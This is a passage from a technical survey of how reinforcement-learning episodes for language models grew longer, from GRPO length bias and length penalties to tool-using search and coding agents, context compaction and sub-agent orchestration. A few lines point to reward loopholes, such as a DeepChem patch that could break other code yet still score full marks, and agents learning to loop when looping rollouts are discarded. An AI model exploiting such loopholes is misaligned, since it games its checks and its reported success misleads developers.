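Suppose the two wrong answers are identical until the short one stops and the long one continues. GRPO penalizes the choice to stop ten times as strongly as the choice to continue. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, continuing becomes more likely relative to stopping. A model that is getting answers wrong therefore learns to keep writing. Dr. GRPO penalizes both choices equally, which removes this bias.

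The effect is reversed for right answers. GRPO reinforces each token of a short right answer more strongly than each token of a long one, so it should make right answers shorter and wrong answers longer. The change in mean length depends on the mix of right and wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer during training and preserved accuracy. They also used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, for 27 hours on eight GPUs. The trained model scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, up from 16.7 per cent before training with the same prompt format. Its context window is only about 4,000 tokens, so the gain can't have depended on very long reasoning.

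Yu and colleagues had also noticed that averaging the loss within each response first did too little to discourage long responses full of repetition and gibberish, so DAPO averages it over all the tokens in a batch instead.

It is harder to tell whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath*, which Liu and colleagues criticise, divides by length, but the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't. The bias may explain some of R1-Zero's growth, but only if DeepSeek's software kept the older formula. The formula in *Kimi k1.5* doesn't divide by length either, and Kimi's responses also grew.

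Several groups also saw responses lengthen under PPO, but this is weak evidence against the idea that GRPO's division by length causes the growth. Although textbook PPO has no such division, Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions and found that all of them divided by length, and had done so since before GRPO existed.

They also questioned what the extra tokens contributed. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found "aha", "wait" and similar phrases in its responses before any RL. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. An earlier pilot study from the same group, Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, found that most such phrases in base models' outputs appeared in responses with wrong answers. This is weaker evidence against reflection than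 it seems, because models reflect more on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. Reflection could help every time and still appear mostly in wrong answers.

The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably right for some runs. R1-Zero's jump in accuracy when the limit doubled is good evidence that at least some of the added length was useful. For open reproductions that copied the older loss formula, a rising length curve is poor evidence of better reasoning unless it comes with separate curves for right and wrong answers. Accuracy can also rise while responses get shorter, as in DeepScaleR's first stage, where they shrank by about a third.

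### Length becomes a setting

Once responses had grown this long, developers started looking for ways to shorten them. Guo and colleagues list overthinking on simple questions among R1's limitations. Moonshot had already added a length penalty. For each group of responses to a question, it computed

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A right answer got λ added to its reward. A wrong answer got λ only if λ was negative. If the responses in a group have 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The shortest response gains half a point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, while the longest loses half a point either way. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early on, so it first trained without it and added it later.

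The rule compares lengths only within a group, so it doesn't push answers to hard questions towards the length of answers to easy ones. But it relies on the shortest right answer to a question being a good one, which is doubtful if that answer was a guess.

In April 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 let users switch the reasoning off or set a budget for it. Lambert notes that most laboratories found it hard to train one model to work both with and without reasoning.

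*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) goes further by building the choice of reasoning length into RL. The V4 models have three modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for these modes, each with its own length penalty and context window, so they learned to reason at different lengths. It then merged its specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Think Max also adds an instruction at the start of the prompt to be as thorough as possible and write out every step and rejected idea.

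DeepSeek also found that longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model. With a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, performed comparably on reasoning tasks to V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. V4-Flash still trailed on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks.

A model trained this way has no single typical episode length, even on a fixed set of questions. DeepSeek measured R1-Zero's episode length as training went on. By V4, length was partly a design decision, so a longer average response in a newer model may reflect the length penalty its developers chose more than the difficulty of its tasks.

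### What the grade covered

In mathematics, the grade covered the final answer and sometimes the format. A program compared the answer it found in the expected place with the stored one, without checking the derivation. R1's training added some rewards that depended on the reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the intended language because the model kept mixing English and Chinese, though this slightly reduced performance. In R1's final stage, a safety model graded the whole response, including the reasoning, while a helpfulness model graded only the final summary.

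The grade reflected steps further back than it had for a chat reply in 2022. An arithmetic slip near the start of a solution can make the answer wrong 10,000 tokens later, and because the answer is checked, RL can discourage the slip or teach the model to look for it. But as in the earlier bug-fixing example, a success also rewards any detours that came before it. Guo and colleagues gave a related reason for avoiding a value function: the final reward is very hard to predict from a partial response when later reasoning may contradict earlier reasoning.

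R1 could only write text during an episode. It had no search engine or calculator, and writing "let me run this" in its chain of thought did not run any code. When it wrote a program, the tests ran after the episode ended. A failed test lowered the score, but the model never saw the error message and could not fix the bug. DeepSeek's data included 8,000 bug fixes from real software projects, and DeepSeek graded these the same way, running the tests after a single response.

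In mid-2025, Interconnects put typical training responses in mathematics and programming at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which is 10 to 100 times InstructGPT's maximum of 1,000. It noted that training still mostly rewarded a single interaction, such as one answer or one program checked against tests. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because the tests took so long to run that they slowed training, and R1 improved only modestly there. R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base.

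## 2025: tool calls, web searches and code repositories inside the episode

DeepSeek's R1 wrote programs during RL but could not run them within an episode. During 2025, several laboratories trained agents that could run a command or a web search, read the result and act on it before the episode ended. WebGPT had worked this way in 2021, but RL had improved it little. The new agents started from much stronger models, and RL doubled or tripled some of their scores.

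### An environment with state

As in Amazon's coding runs, a model repairing a repository sees only part of its environment, and its patch scores 1 or 0 when the tests run at the end. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write what the model has to go on as a history of observations o and actions a:

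hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here o₀ contains the text of the issue, and each later observation is whatever a command printed, including error messages.

When a model reasons about a mathematics problem without tools, the text so far is the entire state. In a repository, the state also includes the files, and the text may not match them because a command can change a file without printing anything. The same test can pass on turn 5 and fail on turn 20 because of an edit on turn 12. The agent in this study edits files by line number. If it inserts three lines near the top of a file and then uses a line number it read before the insertion, it overwrites the wrong line, and the error stays in the file until the model repairs it.

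A web search carries less of this risk because a query adds to what the model has read without changing the web, so the model can return to the same search engine after a mistake. Looking up the wrong person can still misdirect the next twenty searches and use up the budget.

### Excluding tool output from the loss

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to answer factual questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the model wrote a query between two search tags, the software paused generation, added three retrieved passages to the text and let the model continue. During training, an episode ended when the model answered or had taken four actions, and the whole sequence could have at most 4,096 tokens. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference answer.

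One question was where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by RL without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance and found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace, then ran a third search to check the location of McComb. It answered "McComb, Mississippi". In training, the three searches and the answer would have used all four allowed actions.

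Most of the text in such an episode can come from Wikipedia. If the loss covered every token, a successful episode would make the model more likely to write out the passages it had retrieved. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text, giving each token an indicator I(yₜ), which is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. The objective becomes

Σₜ I(yₜ) ℓₜ / Σₜ I(yₜ)

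where ℓₜ is the usual PPO or GRPO term for token t. Suppose the model writes 300 tokens and three searches return 500 tokens each. Without the mask, five-sixths of the terms would concern text the model had not written.

Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven sets of questions from 34.3 to 43.1 per cent, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 26.2 to 30.3 per cent. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a smaller gain, from 34.5 to 36.1 per cent, in a similar test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The size of the benefit probably depends a lot on the model and the training setup.

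Retrieved text also makes length harder to measure. In Search-R1, responses got shorter for the first 100 training steps as the model dropped filler words, then grew as it searched more often. Jin and colleagues attribute the growth to the retrieved passages, so unlike the growth in R1-Zero's responses, it doesn't show that the model was reasoning for longer.

### One repair, from issue to hidden test

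Golubev and colleagues publish one of their tasks in full. It comes from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user reports that `get_shape`, which returns a dataset's dimensions, gives the wrong answer after `set_shard`, which overwrites part of the dataset, and says the fix is probably simple. When the user creates a dataset with ten rows and removes one, `get_shape` still gives ten.

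The paper doesn't include a rollout for this task, but its tools and instructions suggest roughly how one would go:

1. The software starts a container with DeepChem as it was before the fix. It gives the model the issue, along with instructions that recommend reproducing the error first and forbid changing existing tests.
2. The model searches for `set_shard` and opens the file that defines it, which has more than 2,000 lines.
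3. It copies the user's example into a short script and runs it. The script prints ten instead of nine, which confirms the bug.
4. It reads both functions and works out that `get_shape` is using a saved record of the old dimensions.
5. It adds a line to `set_shard`. DeepChem's developers fixed the bug by setting a flag called `legacy_metadata` there, apparently so that `get_shape` would stop trusting the saved record.
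6. It runs the script again, sees nine, deletes the script and submits.
7. The software applies the model's patch and runs a test that the model has never seen. The test creates ten random rows, removes one and checks that nine remain.

The hidden test is almost the same as the example in the issue, so a model that carefully reproduces the bug can largely predict what the test will check. The task's record lists this as the only test that must go from failing to passing, and lists none that must keep passing. The reward depends only on the parts of the final repository that the tests examine, so a patch that fixed `get_shape` but broke something else in DeepChem would apparently still score 1.

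A correct patch did not always earn a full point, because the reward included a penalty for episodes of more than ten turns. For an episode of n turns with a limit of T_max, the penalty was

(10 − n) / (T_max − 10)

With a limit of 40 turns, a success after 25 turns scored 0.5, and a success after 40 scored 0, the same as giving up within ten turns. The limit later rose to 80, which also weakened the penalty, so the same two successes would have scored 0.79 and 0.57. The average number of turns then grew significantly. Golubev and colleagues suggest that the agent was reasoning at greater length to solve harder tasks, but the weaker penalty probably contributed.

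### Training coding agents

Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was that it often wrote commands in the wrong format. They ran it ten times on each training task and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 rollouts that passed the tests, which raised its score to 20.5 per cent. They then trained it with RL in two stages, with ten rollouts per task.

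| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context limit in training | 65,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens |
| Turn limit in training | 40 | 80 |
| Training tasks | 7,249 | 2,028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| SWE-rebench, May 2025 tasks | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| SWE-rebench, June 2025 tasks | 31.2% | 31.7% |

Most of the improvement came in the first stage. The second stage added 3.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but did not clearly help on SWE-rebench tasks, which come from GitHub and were not in the training set. The stage 2 model also had twice as much context during testing. These results are weak evidence that training on longer episodes made the model better, though the training did make it take more turns.

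Tests that fail intermittently can give a correct patch a score of 0, so the team ran each task's tests 50 times and dropped tasks whose results varied. The team also warns against discarding rollouts that exceed the context limit, a common way to reduce noise in the reward. In its runs, the agent was often stuck repeating itself in these rollouts. Discarding them removes the penalty for looping, so the agent can loop more often.

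Luo and colleagues also used RL on coding tasks to train DeepSWE, which they released in 2025. (A separate 2026 benchmark for coding agents has the same name.) According to Golubev and colleagues, training raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0 per cent, for the underlying Qwen3-32B, to 42.2 per cent. Neither team trained on a stronger model's rollouts. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which is the same size, did learn from a stronger model, and its score rose from 14.3 to 40.2 per cent. At this point RL had no clear advantage in final score, but it didn't need a better model to copy, which matters most to laboratories whose own model is already among the best.

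OpenAI released its coding agent Codex in May 2025. *Introducing Codex* describes the model behind it, codex-1, as a version of o3 trained by RL on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. The training aimed to make the model write code in the style people prefer, follow instructions precisely and keep running tests until they passed. The system card (OpenAI, 2025) adds that each deployed agent works in its own container without internet access. OpenAI did not disclose how many turns or tokens the training episodes took, how many environments it used, or how it computed the reward.

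In July 2025, two Chinese laboratories reported how many episodes they could run in parallel during training. Alibaba said its system for training Qwen3-Coder could run 20,000 environments at once, and Moonshot said the sandboxes it used for coding tasks in training Kimi K2 supported more than 10,000. These figures don't show how long an episode lasted or how many different tasks there were.

### Search agents get more turns

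OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports, in February 2025. Its system card, *Deep research*, says that the model learned through RL to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code. During training, a reasoning model graded responses against a known answer or, for more open-ended tasks, a rubric. OpenAI published no turn or token counts for training. *Introducing deep research* told users that they could step away and wait for a notification, but that describes the finished product, not the training episodes.

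Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports an average of 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 URLs per task, but does not specify whether these averages come from training or later use. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, almost entirely through RL.

Long web pages were the main obstacle to longer episodes. An agent that kept every page could fill its context within ten iterations. Moonshot let the model discard documents it no longer needed, which extended single rollouts to more than 50 iterations. In an early experiment, a model trained this way used 30 per cent more iterations and performed better.

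Moonshot also discounted the reward in correct rollouts, which is almost never done in RLHF, but it does not give the value of the discount factor γ. If γ were 0.95 and the final reward 1, the first step of a correct ten-step rollout would get 0.63, and the first step of a correct 40-step rollout would get 0.14. Discounting favours short solutions and gives the first search in a long rollout very little credit, even if that search made the answer possible.

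Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, argued that low turn limits had kept open-source agents from learning complex searches. One of their examples asks how many medals China had won at the 2012 Olympics, as of the end of 2024. Websites disagree because officials later disqualified athletes for doping, so an agent has to find the conflicting counts and work out why they differ. An agent limited to four actions, as in Search-R1, has little room to do this.

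The 32-billion-parameter version of the ASearcher agent had a training limit of 128 turns. A higher limit does little if the model can answer after two searches, so its developers also made the questions harder. They started with simple ones, such as when Michael P. Hein was born. An automated agent then replaced the name of Hein, a former county executive in New York, with facts about him. It also made details vaguer, changing "Catskill Mountain Railroad" to "a historic mountain railway". The second stage of training kept only questions that took at least five tool calls.

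The longest training rollouts had more than 100 tool calls and 400,000 generated tokens. Another passage in the same paper gives lower figures for training step 200: a maximum of around 40 calls, with occasional peaks of 70, and about 150,000 tokens. The larger numbers may come from the harder second stage. Both sets of figures are maximums, and the typical rollout was probably much shorter, since the longest had up to a hundred times as many tokens as the short ones.

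ASearcher could generate 400,000 tokens without a context window of that length because the software dropped old reasoning and gave the model only the most recent 25,000 characters of its history. This kept the input to each call under 10,000 tokens. The model also summarized web pages itself, and RL trained it on both summarizing and searching. To avoid waiting for the longest rollouts, the software updated the model as soon as enough others had finished. A long rollout could therefore span several versions of the model, as in Kimi k1.5.

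RL raised ASearcher's scores by 15.0 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and by 22.4 on the search benchmark xBench-DeepSearch. When Gao and colleagues forced the trained agent to take a minimum number of turns, its accuracy rose as the minimum increased, which suggests that the extra searching itself helped.

MiroMind's *MiroThinker* (2025) describes an agent that can make up to 600 tool calls with a context window of 256,000 tokens. These are evaluation settings, and the paper gives no turn limit for training. The agent keeps all its reasoning and actions in context but only the five most recent tool outputs. On four benchmarks, the version trained with RL used its tools much more than the version trained only on demonstrations, and scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher on average.

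MiroMind calls this relationship "interactive scaling". The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the extra interactions, because RL could also have taught the model to write better queries or read results more carefully. ASearcher's forced-turn test is better evidence because it changed the number of turns without retraining the model. MiroMind also found that some of the additional tool calls were redundant or contributed little.

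MiroMind's software also discarded failed rollouts in which the model kept repeating an action, which is close to what Golubev and colleagues advise against. MiroMind did this to keep uninformative failures out of the data, and does not report whether the agent repeated actions more often as a result. The advice may apply less to search, but neither paper tests that.

This work continued in 2026, when *REDSearcher* reported that training rollouts for deep search often reached up to 128,000 tokens. MiroMind's largest 2025 model scored 47.1 per cent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports 88.2 per cent for that model's successor, H1.

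| Source | Published length | Type of figure | Basis of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 4 actions, 4,096 tokens | Training limit | Exact match with a known answer |
| Moonshot AI | 23 steps | Mean, setting not stated | Final outcome, discounted by step |
| Golubev and colleagues | 80 turns, 131,000-token context | Training limit | Tests on the final repository, minus a length penalty |
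| Gao and colleagues | 128 turns | Training limit | Final answer, graded by a model |
| Gao and colleagues | Over 100 calls, over 400,000 generated tokens | Longest training rollouts | Final answer, graded by a model |
| *MiroThinker* | 600 turns, 256,000-token context | Evaluation limit | Final answer, graded by a model, minus a format penalty |

The reward for correctness in these search agents depended on the final answer, so careful checking raised the reward only when it corrected the answer. An agent that found the right medal count on an unreliable website scored as well as one that traced it to an official report.

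### DR Tulu 2 and simulated search

Training with live search is expensive. *ZeroSearch* puts the price of about 64,000 Google queries at $587. A small language model imitating a search engine handled the same number for $18 of GPU time. Search providers also limit how fast customers can send queries, so beyond some point adding GPUs no longer speeds up training. *DR Tulu* (2025), from Ai2, used live web search, browsing and paper search in training.

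In its successor, *DR Tulu 2* (2026), Chen, Faria and colleagues replace the live web with a local collection of documents. They start with an existing collection and as few as 100 seeds, such as a company name. A research agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a way to check the answer. The software predicts what another agent would search for to answer the question, and downloads the relevant web pages once. During training, every search runs on the local copy.

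The average time a rollout spent waiting for search results fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds, a 233-fold reduction, and the cost of search fell from $4,548 to $17.52. The model still had to generate its text, so training as a whole did not speed up by the same factor. The change doesn't shorten episodes in turns or tokens.

Earlier studies had found that agents trained on local collections did worse on the real web, but DR Tulu 2 did not have this problem. In tests on the live web, its accuracy was 27.5 per cent before training, 35.4 per cent after training on the live web and 38.2 per cent after training in the simulation. Adding the downloaded pages worked better than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

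The final model has only 4 billion parameters but averaged 49.3 per cent on ten research benchmarks, compared with 39.6 per cent for the best earlier open agent. Unexpectedly, training with a weaker search engine led to higher accuracy on the live web. With poorer search results, the model learned to search for longer.

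## Late 2025 to mid-2026: episodes longer than the context window

In most of the 2025 training runs, an episode had to fit in one context window. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its history at every call fills a 64,000-token window after about 64 calls, whether or not it has finished the task. Some search agents avoided this by discarding old pages or reasoning. From late 2025, several developers had the model write a summary when the window filled up, then continue from that summary. They trained the model to write these summaries using the same reward as for the rest of the work.

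### Why a larger window was not enough

In the tic-tac-toe experiment by Tan and colleagues, learning collapsed soon after episodes reached the context limit. Raising the limit takes a lot of GPU memory. For Llama 3.1 70B, Tan and colleagues put the memory for a training batch at about 97 GB with a context of 4,096 tokens and 354 GB with 8,192. Moving the intermediate data between machines is also slow. When they trained a model with over 200 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs, a 32,000-token context produced nearly a terabyte of this data, which took more than 20 minutes to send, over a quarter of each training iteration.

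The EARL software spreads the model over more GPUs as contexts lengthen and sends data directly to the machines that need it. This makes longer contexts practical, but an episode still has to end when the context window is full.

### Compaction inside an episode

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure for coding agents:

1. The model works on the task as usual, and the software tracks how much of the context window is left.
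2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the software adds an instruction to summarise the work so far, including the request, the files changed, the errors and the remaining tasks.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word.
5. The model continues the same task. It can summarise up to three times.
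6. When the rollout ends, the software grades the result. The reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries.

Li and colleagues decided against scoring the summaries separately because a hand-designed quality score might not reflect which details the model would need later. Training instead rewards a summary for how much it helps in a later context. If a summary leaves out the path of a half-edited file, the model may fail the task, and the low reward makes similar summaries less likely.

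Summarization lets an episode run longer than the context window. With a window of L tokens and up to S summaries, an episode can use up to L × (S + 1) tokens of context, or 320,000 tokens for an 80,000-token window and three summaries. The amount of new material is somewhat smaller, because every context after the first begins with a summary and some repeated turns.

The quality of the summaries affects how many tasks a model solves. Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash do the coding while different models wrote the summaries. It solved 49.0 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the worst summariser, 50.5 per cent with its own summaries, and 55.5 per cent with the best summariser.

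### One rollout, several training samples

Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, work out how to train on such a rollout. They had released the work in 2025 as *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management*. A rollout with I summaries becomes I + 1 trajectories, where a trajectory is an unbroken sequence of model calls. Each trajectory after the first starts with the original prompt and the previous summary. It ends with the next summary or, if it is the last, with the final answer. The policy gradient is

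∇J = E[ R Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | x, mᵢ₋₁, hₜ) ]

Here R is the final reward, x is the prompt, mᵢ₋₁ is the summary at the start of trajectory i, and hₜ is what has happened since that summary. The inner sum covers every model call in the trajectory, including the one that writes the next summary. The only change from the ordinary policy gradient is that each action depends on a summary instead of the full history. Existing training software can therefore process each trajectory as a normal sample, and no sample needs to be much longer than one window.

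Their algorithm, SUPO, is a variant of GRPO that compares whole rollouts and gives every trajectory in a rollout the same advantage. Comparing individual trajectories instead would weaken the signal from long successes. In the earlier group of four bug fixes, only rollout A succeeded. If A wrote two summaries and the others none, comparing rollouts gives a mean reward of 0.25 and a scaled advantage of 1.73 for A. Comparing trajectories counts A's success three times among six samples, which raises the mean to 0.5 and lowers A's scaled advantage to 1.00.

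Lu and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. In CodeGym, the model solves programming problems by calling functions one at a time. In BrowseComp-Plus, it searches a fixed collection of documents.

| Method | CodeGym: context | CodeGym: accuracy | Search: context | Search: accuracy | Search: tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no summaries | 32K | 44.5% | 64K | 39.0% | 6.7 |
| SUPO | 4K × 8 | 47.7% | 64K × 3 | 53.0% | 19.2 |
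| SUPO, comparing trajectories | 4K × 8 | 42.1% | 64K × 3 | 49.0% | 17.5 |
| SUPO, keeping unfinished rollouts | 4K × 8 | 45.3% | 64K × 3 | 44.0% | 10.7 |

The CodeGym comparison is fairer than the search comparison because both methods could use 32,000 tokens in total. SUPO solved only four more of the 128 problems, but it did so with a window one-eighth as long. On the search task, SUPO had three times as much total context as GRPO, so its 14-point gain comes partly from having more room to search.

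Two summaries, one from before training and one from after, show what the model learned. The task was to compare students two at a time and count the pairs in which the first was shorter than the second. Before training, the model's summary gave a count of 28 but not where it had stopped. After training, its summary gave a count of 41, which is correct for that point in the list, and named the next pair to compare, students 5 and 7.

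The last row of the table covers rollouts that hit the limit on steps or summaries before giving an answer. These rollouts score zero, so training on them penalises every summary they contain, including good ones. When Lu and colleagues kept them in the update, the model increasingly finished within one context, and its success rate on rollouts with summaries fell to zero during training. Leaving the unfinished rollouts out of the update prevented this.

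Golubev and colleagues had advised the opposite, because their unfinished rollouts were often stuck in loops. The better choice probably depends on whether most unfinished rollouts are making progress or repeating themselves.

### Weighting work and summaries

Li and colleagues use PPO with a value function and run only one rollout per task. Running a group of rollouts per task would mean waiting for the slowest one, and that wait is even longer when some rollouts write three summaries and others write none. They train the summaries and the work as separate samples, so they had to solve two weighting problems.

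The first comes from differences in length. Suppose a rollout has 30,000 tokens of work and a 1,000-token summary. If the work and the summary were samples with equal weight, each summary token would count 30 times as much as each work token. A rollout with several summaries would also count more than one without any. Li and colleagues give every token the same weight.

The second comes from distance. Since the software processes the samples separately, it places the final reward at the end of each one. An early summary then looks as if it came just before the success, even if hours of work came in between. PPO's advantage estimate normally shrinks the influence of later rewards by a factor λ, slightly below 1, for each token of distance. To restore the missing distance, Li and colleagues multiply a sample's advantages by

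λᴺ

where N is the number of tokens that the model wrote in later samples of the same rollout. (The full formula uses γλ, but γ is 1.) If λ is 0.9999 and N is 10,000, the advantages shrink to about 37 per cent of their original size. This is an approximation, since an exact calculation would have to work backwards through the samples in order.

Both corrections improved the results for GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Trained with the full method, the model solved 66.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified sample. It solved 63.0 per cent without the distance correction and 60.0 per cent, almost the same as before RL, without equal token weights.

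The next table compares training methods, all tested with up to three summaries. The smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, had a 64,000-token window, and GLM-4.5-Air had an 80,000-token one.

| Training | Flash: SWE-bench Verified | Flash: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air: SWE-bench Verified | Air: Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| RL without compaction | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
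| RL with compaction, summaries not trained | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

RL without compaction made Flash slightly worse at working from summaries, though it helped Air. Training the models to write the summaries added only 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but 4.5 to 7.8 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

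Li and colleagues also trained Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window, where it solved 64.0 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified sample. The CompactionRL model solved 66.4 per cent, but it had up to twice as much total context across its four windows. It solved 61.8 per cent in a single 160,000-token window. Training with summaries looks like a good substitute for a larger window, but the resulting skill doesn't fully carry over to working without summaries.

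Most of the training episodes were probably much shorter than the 320,000-token ceiling. The Air run generated 442 million tokens over 11,092 rollouts, or about 40,000 per rollout, not counting tool output. Its 100 updates used 128 samples each, or about 1.15 samples per rollout, so most rollouts probably finished without a summary.

Li and colleagues say that the developers of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, used CompactionRL in its training.

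### What developers trained and what they observed

OpenAI released GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, a model trained for compaction, in November 2025. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes it as the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows and reports that it worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. The announcement doesn't give the length of any training episode or say whether a reward covered the summaries produced during compaction. The Decoder noted that OpenAI hadn't shared details of the tasks behind the 24-hour figure.

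Summaries can let a model work for much longer than it did in training. Lu and colleagues trained their search agent with at most two summaries. When they allowed up to 23 in testing, its accuracy rose from 53 to 60 per cent. *Reasoning Cache* reports a method that also uses summaries and lets models reason for about ten times as long as they did in training.

Compaction can also work without special training. *CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method that shortens or drops old text but never rewrites it. Each round of compaction starts from the original text, so errors can't build up as they can when a model summarises its own summaries. The method cut costs by up to half without lowering performance on Terminal-Bench. On a benchmark for speeding up GPU programs, an agent using the method reached a 2.23-fold speedup after 200 steps and 3.58-fold after 400, in sessions of more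 than a million tokens.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes its training more fully in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Each training rollout can contain several stretches of work joined by summaries, and the final reward applies to every token the model writes. Cursor introduced this technique with Composer 1.5. Cursor trains the model in the same harness that its customers use, and also trains it on live users' reactions in a separate process. Unlike Lu and colleagues, Cursor kept overlong rollouts in the update, because excluding them had shown no benefit in small tests and summaries made them rare.

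Composer 2's reward also includes a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units raises the penalty by 2 points, while going from 99 to 102 raises it by about 0.3. The penalty therefore discourages wasted effort on easy tasks but adds little for further work in an episode that is already long.

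*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) compared trained summaries with those produced by a carefully written prompt. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompted ones averaged more than 5,000. The trained summaries also caused half as much compaction error on Cursor's own benchmark. CompactionRL's summaries, by contrast, grew longer and more detailed during training. Cursor's effort penalty may explain part of the difference.

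Cassano and Rush say that training covered episodes much longer than the context window, but they don't give a length. In their best-known example, which comes from a test rather than training, an early version of the model got the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor in 170 turns. At one point it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000. The summary listed the fixes so far and included a warning not to remove a table that the simulator needed, along with a note that the game still crashed before drawing a picture.

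*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, July 2026) describes similar training at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. During RL, the model learned to summarise the state of its work and resume from the summary. An alternating length penalty encouraged it to write concisely without giving up correctness. Pan and colleagues attribute the careful exploration and concise reasoning they observed in the trained model to the training setup.

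Cognition trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7, which had already had extensive RL, and the score on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark rose from 30.1 to 42.3 per cent. Cognition also improved its training data and the stability of its runs, so the gain doesn't show how much compaction contributed. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says that the next model, released in September, built on the same recipe. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) credits much of the November model's improvement in coding to training aimed at general intelligence and long tasks.

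Many sessions in real use never need a summary. *SWE-MeM and the Case for Learned Compaction* (2026) cites a study in which compaction occurred in 18.4 per cent of sessions with OpenAI's Codex. It also describes SWE-MeM, a method from June 2026 that lets the model choose when to summarise and which steps to replace. The model can compress a finished part of the task before the window is full, whereas a fixed trigger might cause compaction halfway through tracking down a bug.

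### Dividing an episode among sub-agents

An agent can also save space in its context by giving parts of a task to other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes Moonshot's version, Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator agent creates sub-agents and assigns them subtasks. The sub-agents work in parallel, each with its own context window, and report their results to the orchestrator.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the loss excluded their output, as it excludes tool output. A single grade on the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did well, so it would have been a poor guide for training them. The drawback is that a sub-agent can't learn from its own mistakes. If it searches carelessly and the answer is wrong, the update changes only how the orchestrator assigns work and uses the results.

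The reward had three parts:

r = r_perf + w₁ r_parallel + w₂ r_finish

The first part, r_perf, scored the result of the whole task. The second rewarded the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to end up doing everything itself. On its own, that reward would encourage it to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the third part rewarded completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced w₁ and w₂ to zero during training, so the final reward depended only on the result of the whole task.

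Moonshot limited episodes by their "critical steps", which count only the longest sub-agent in each parallel group:

critical steps = Σₜ ( main-agent stepsₜ + maxᵢ sub-agent stepsₜ,ᵢ )

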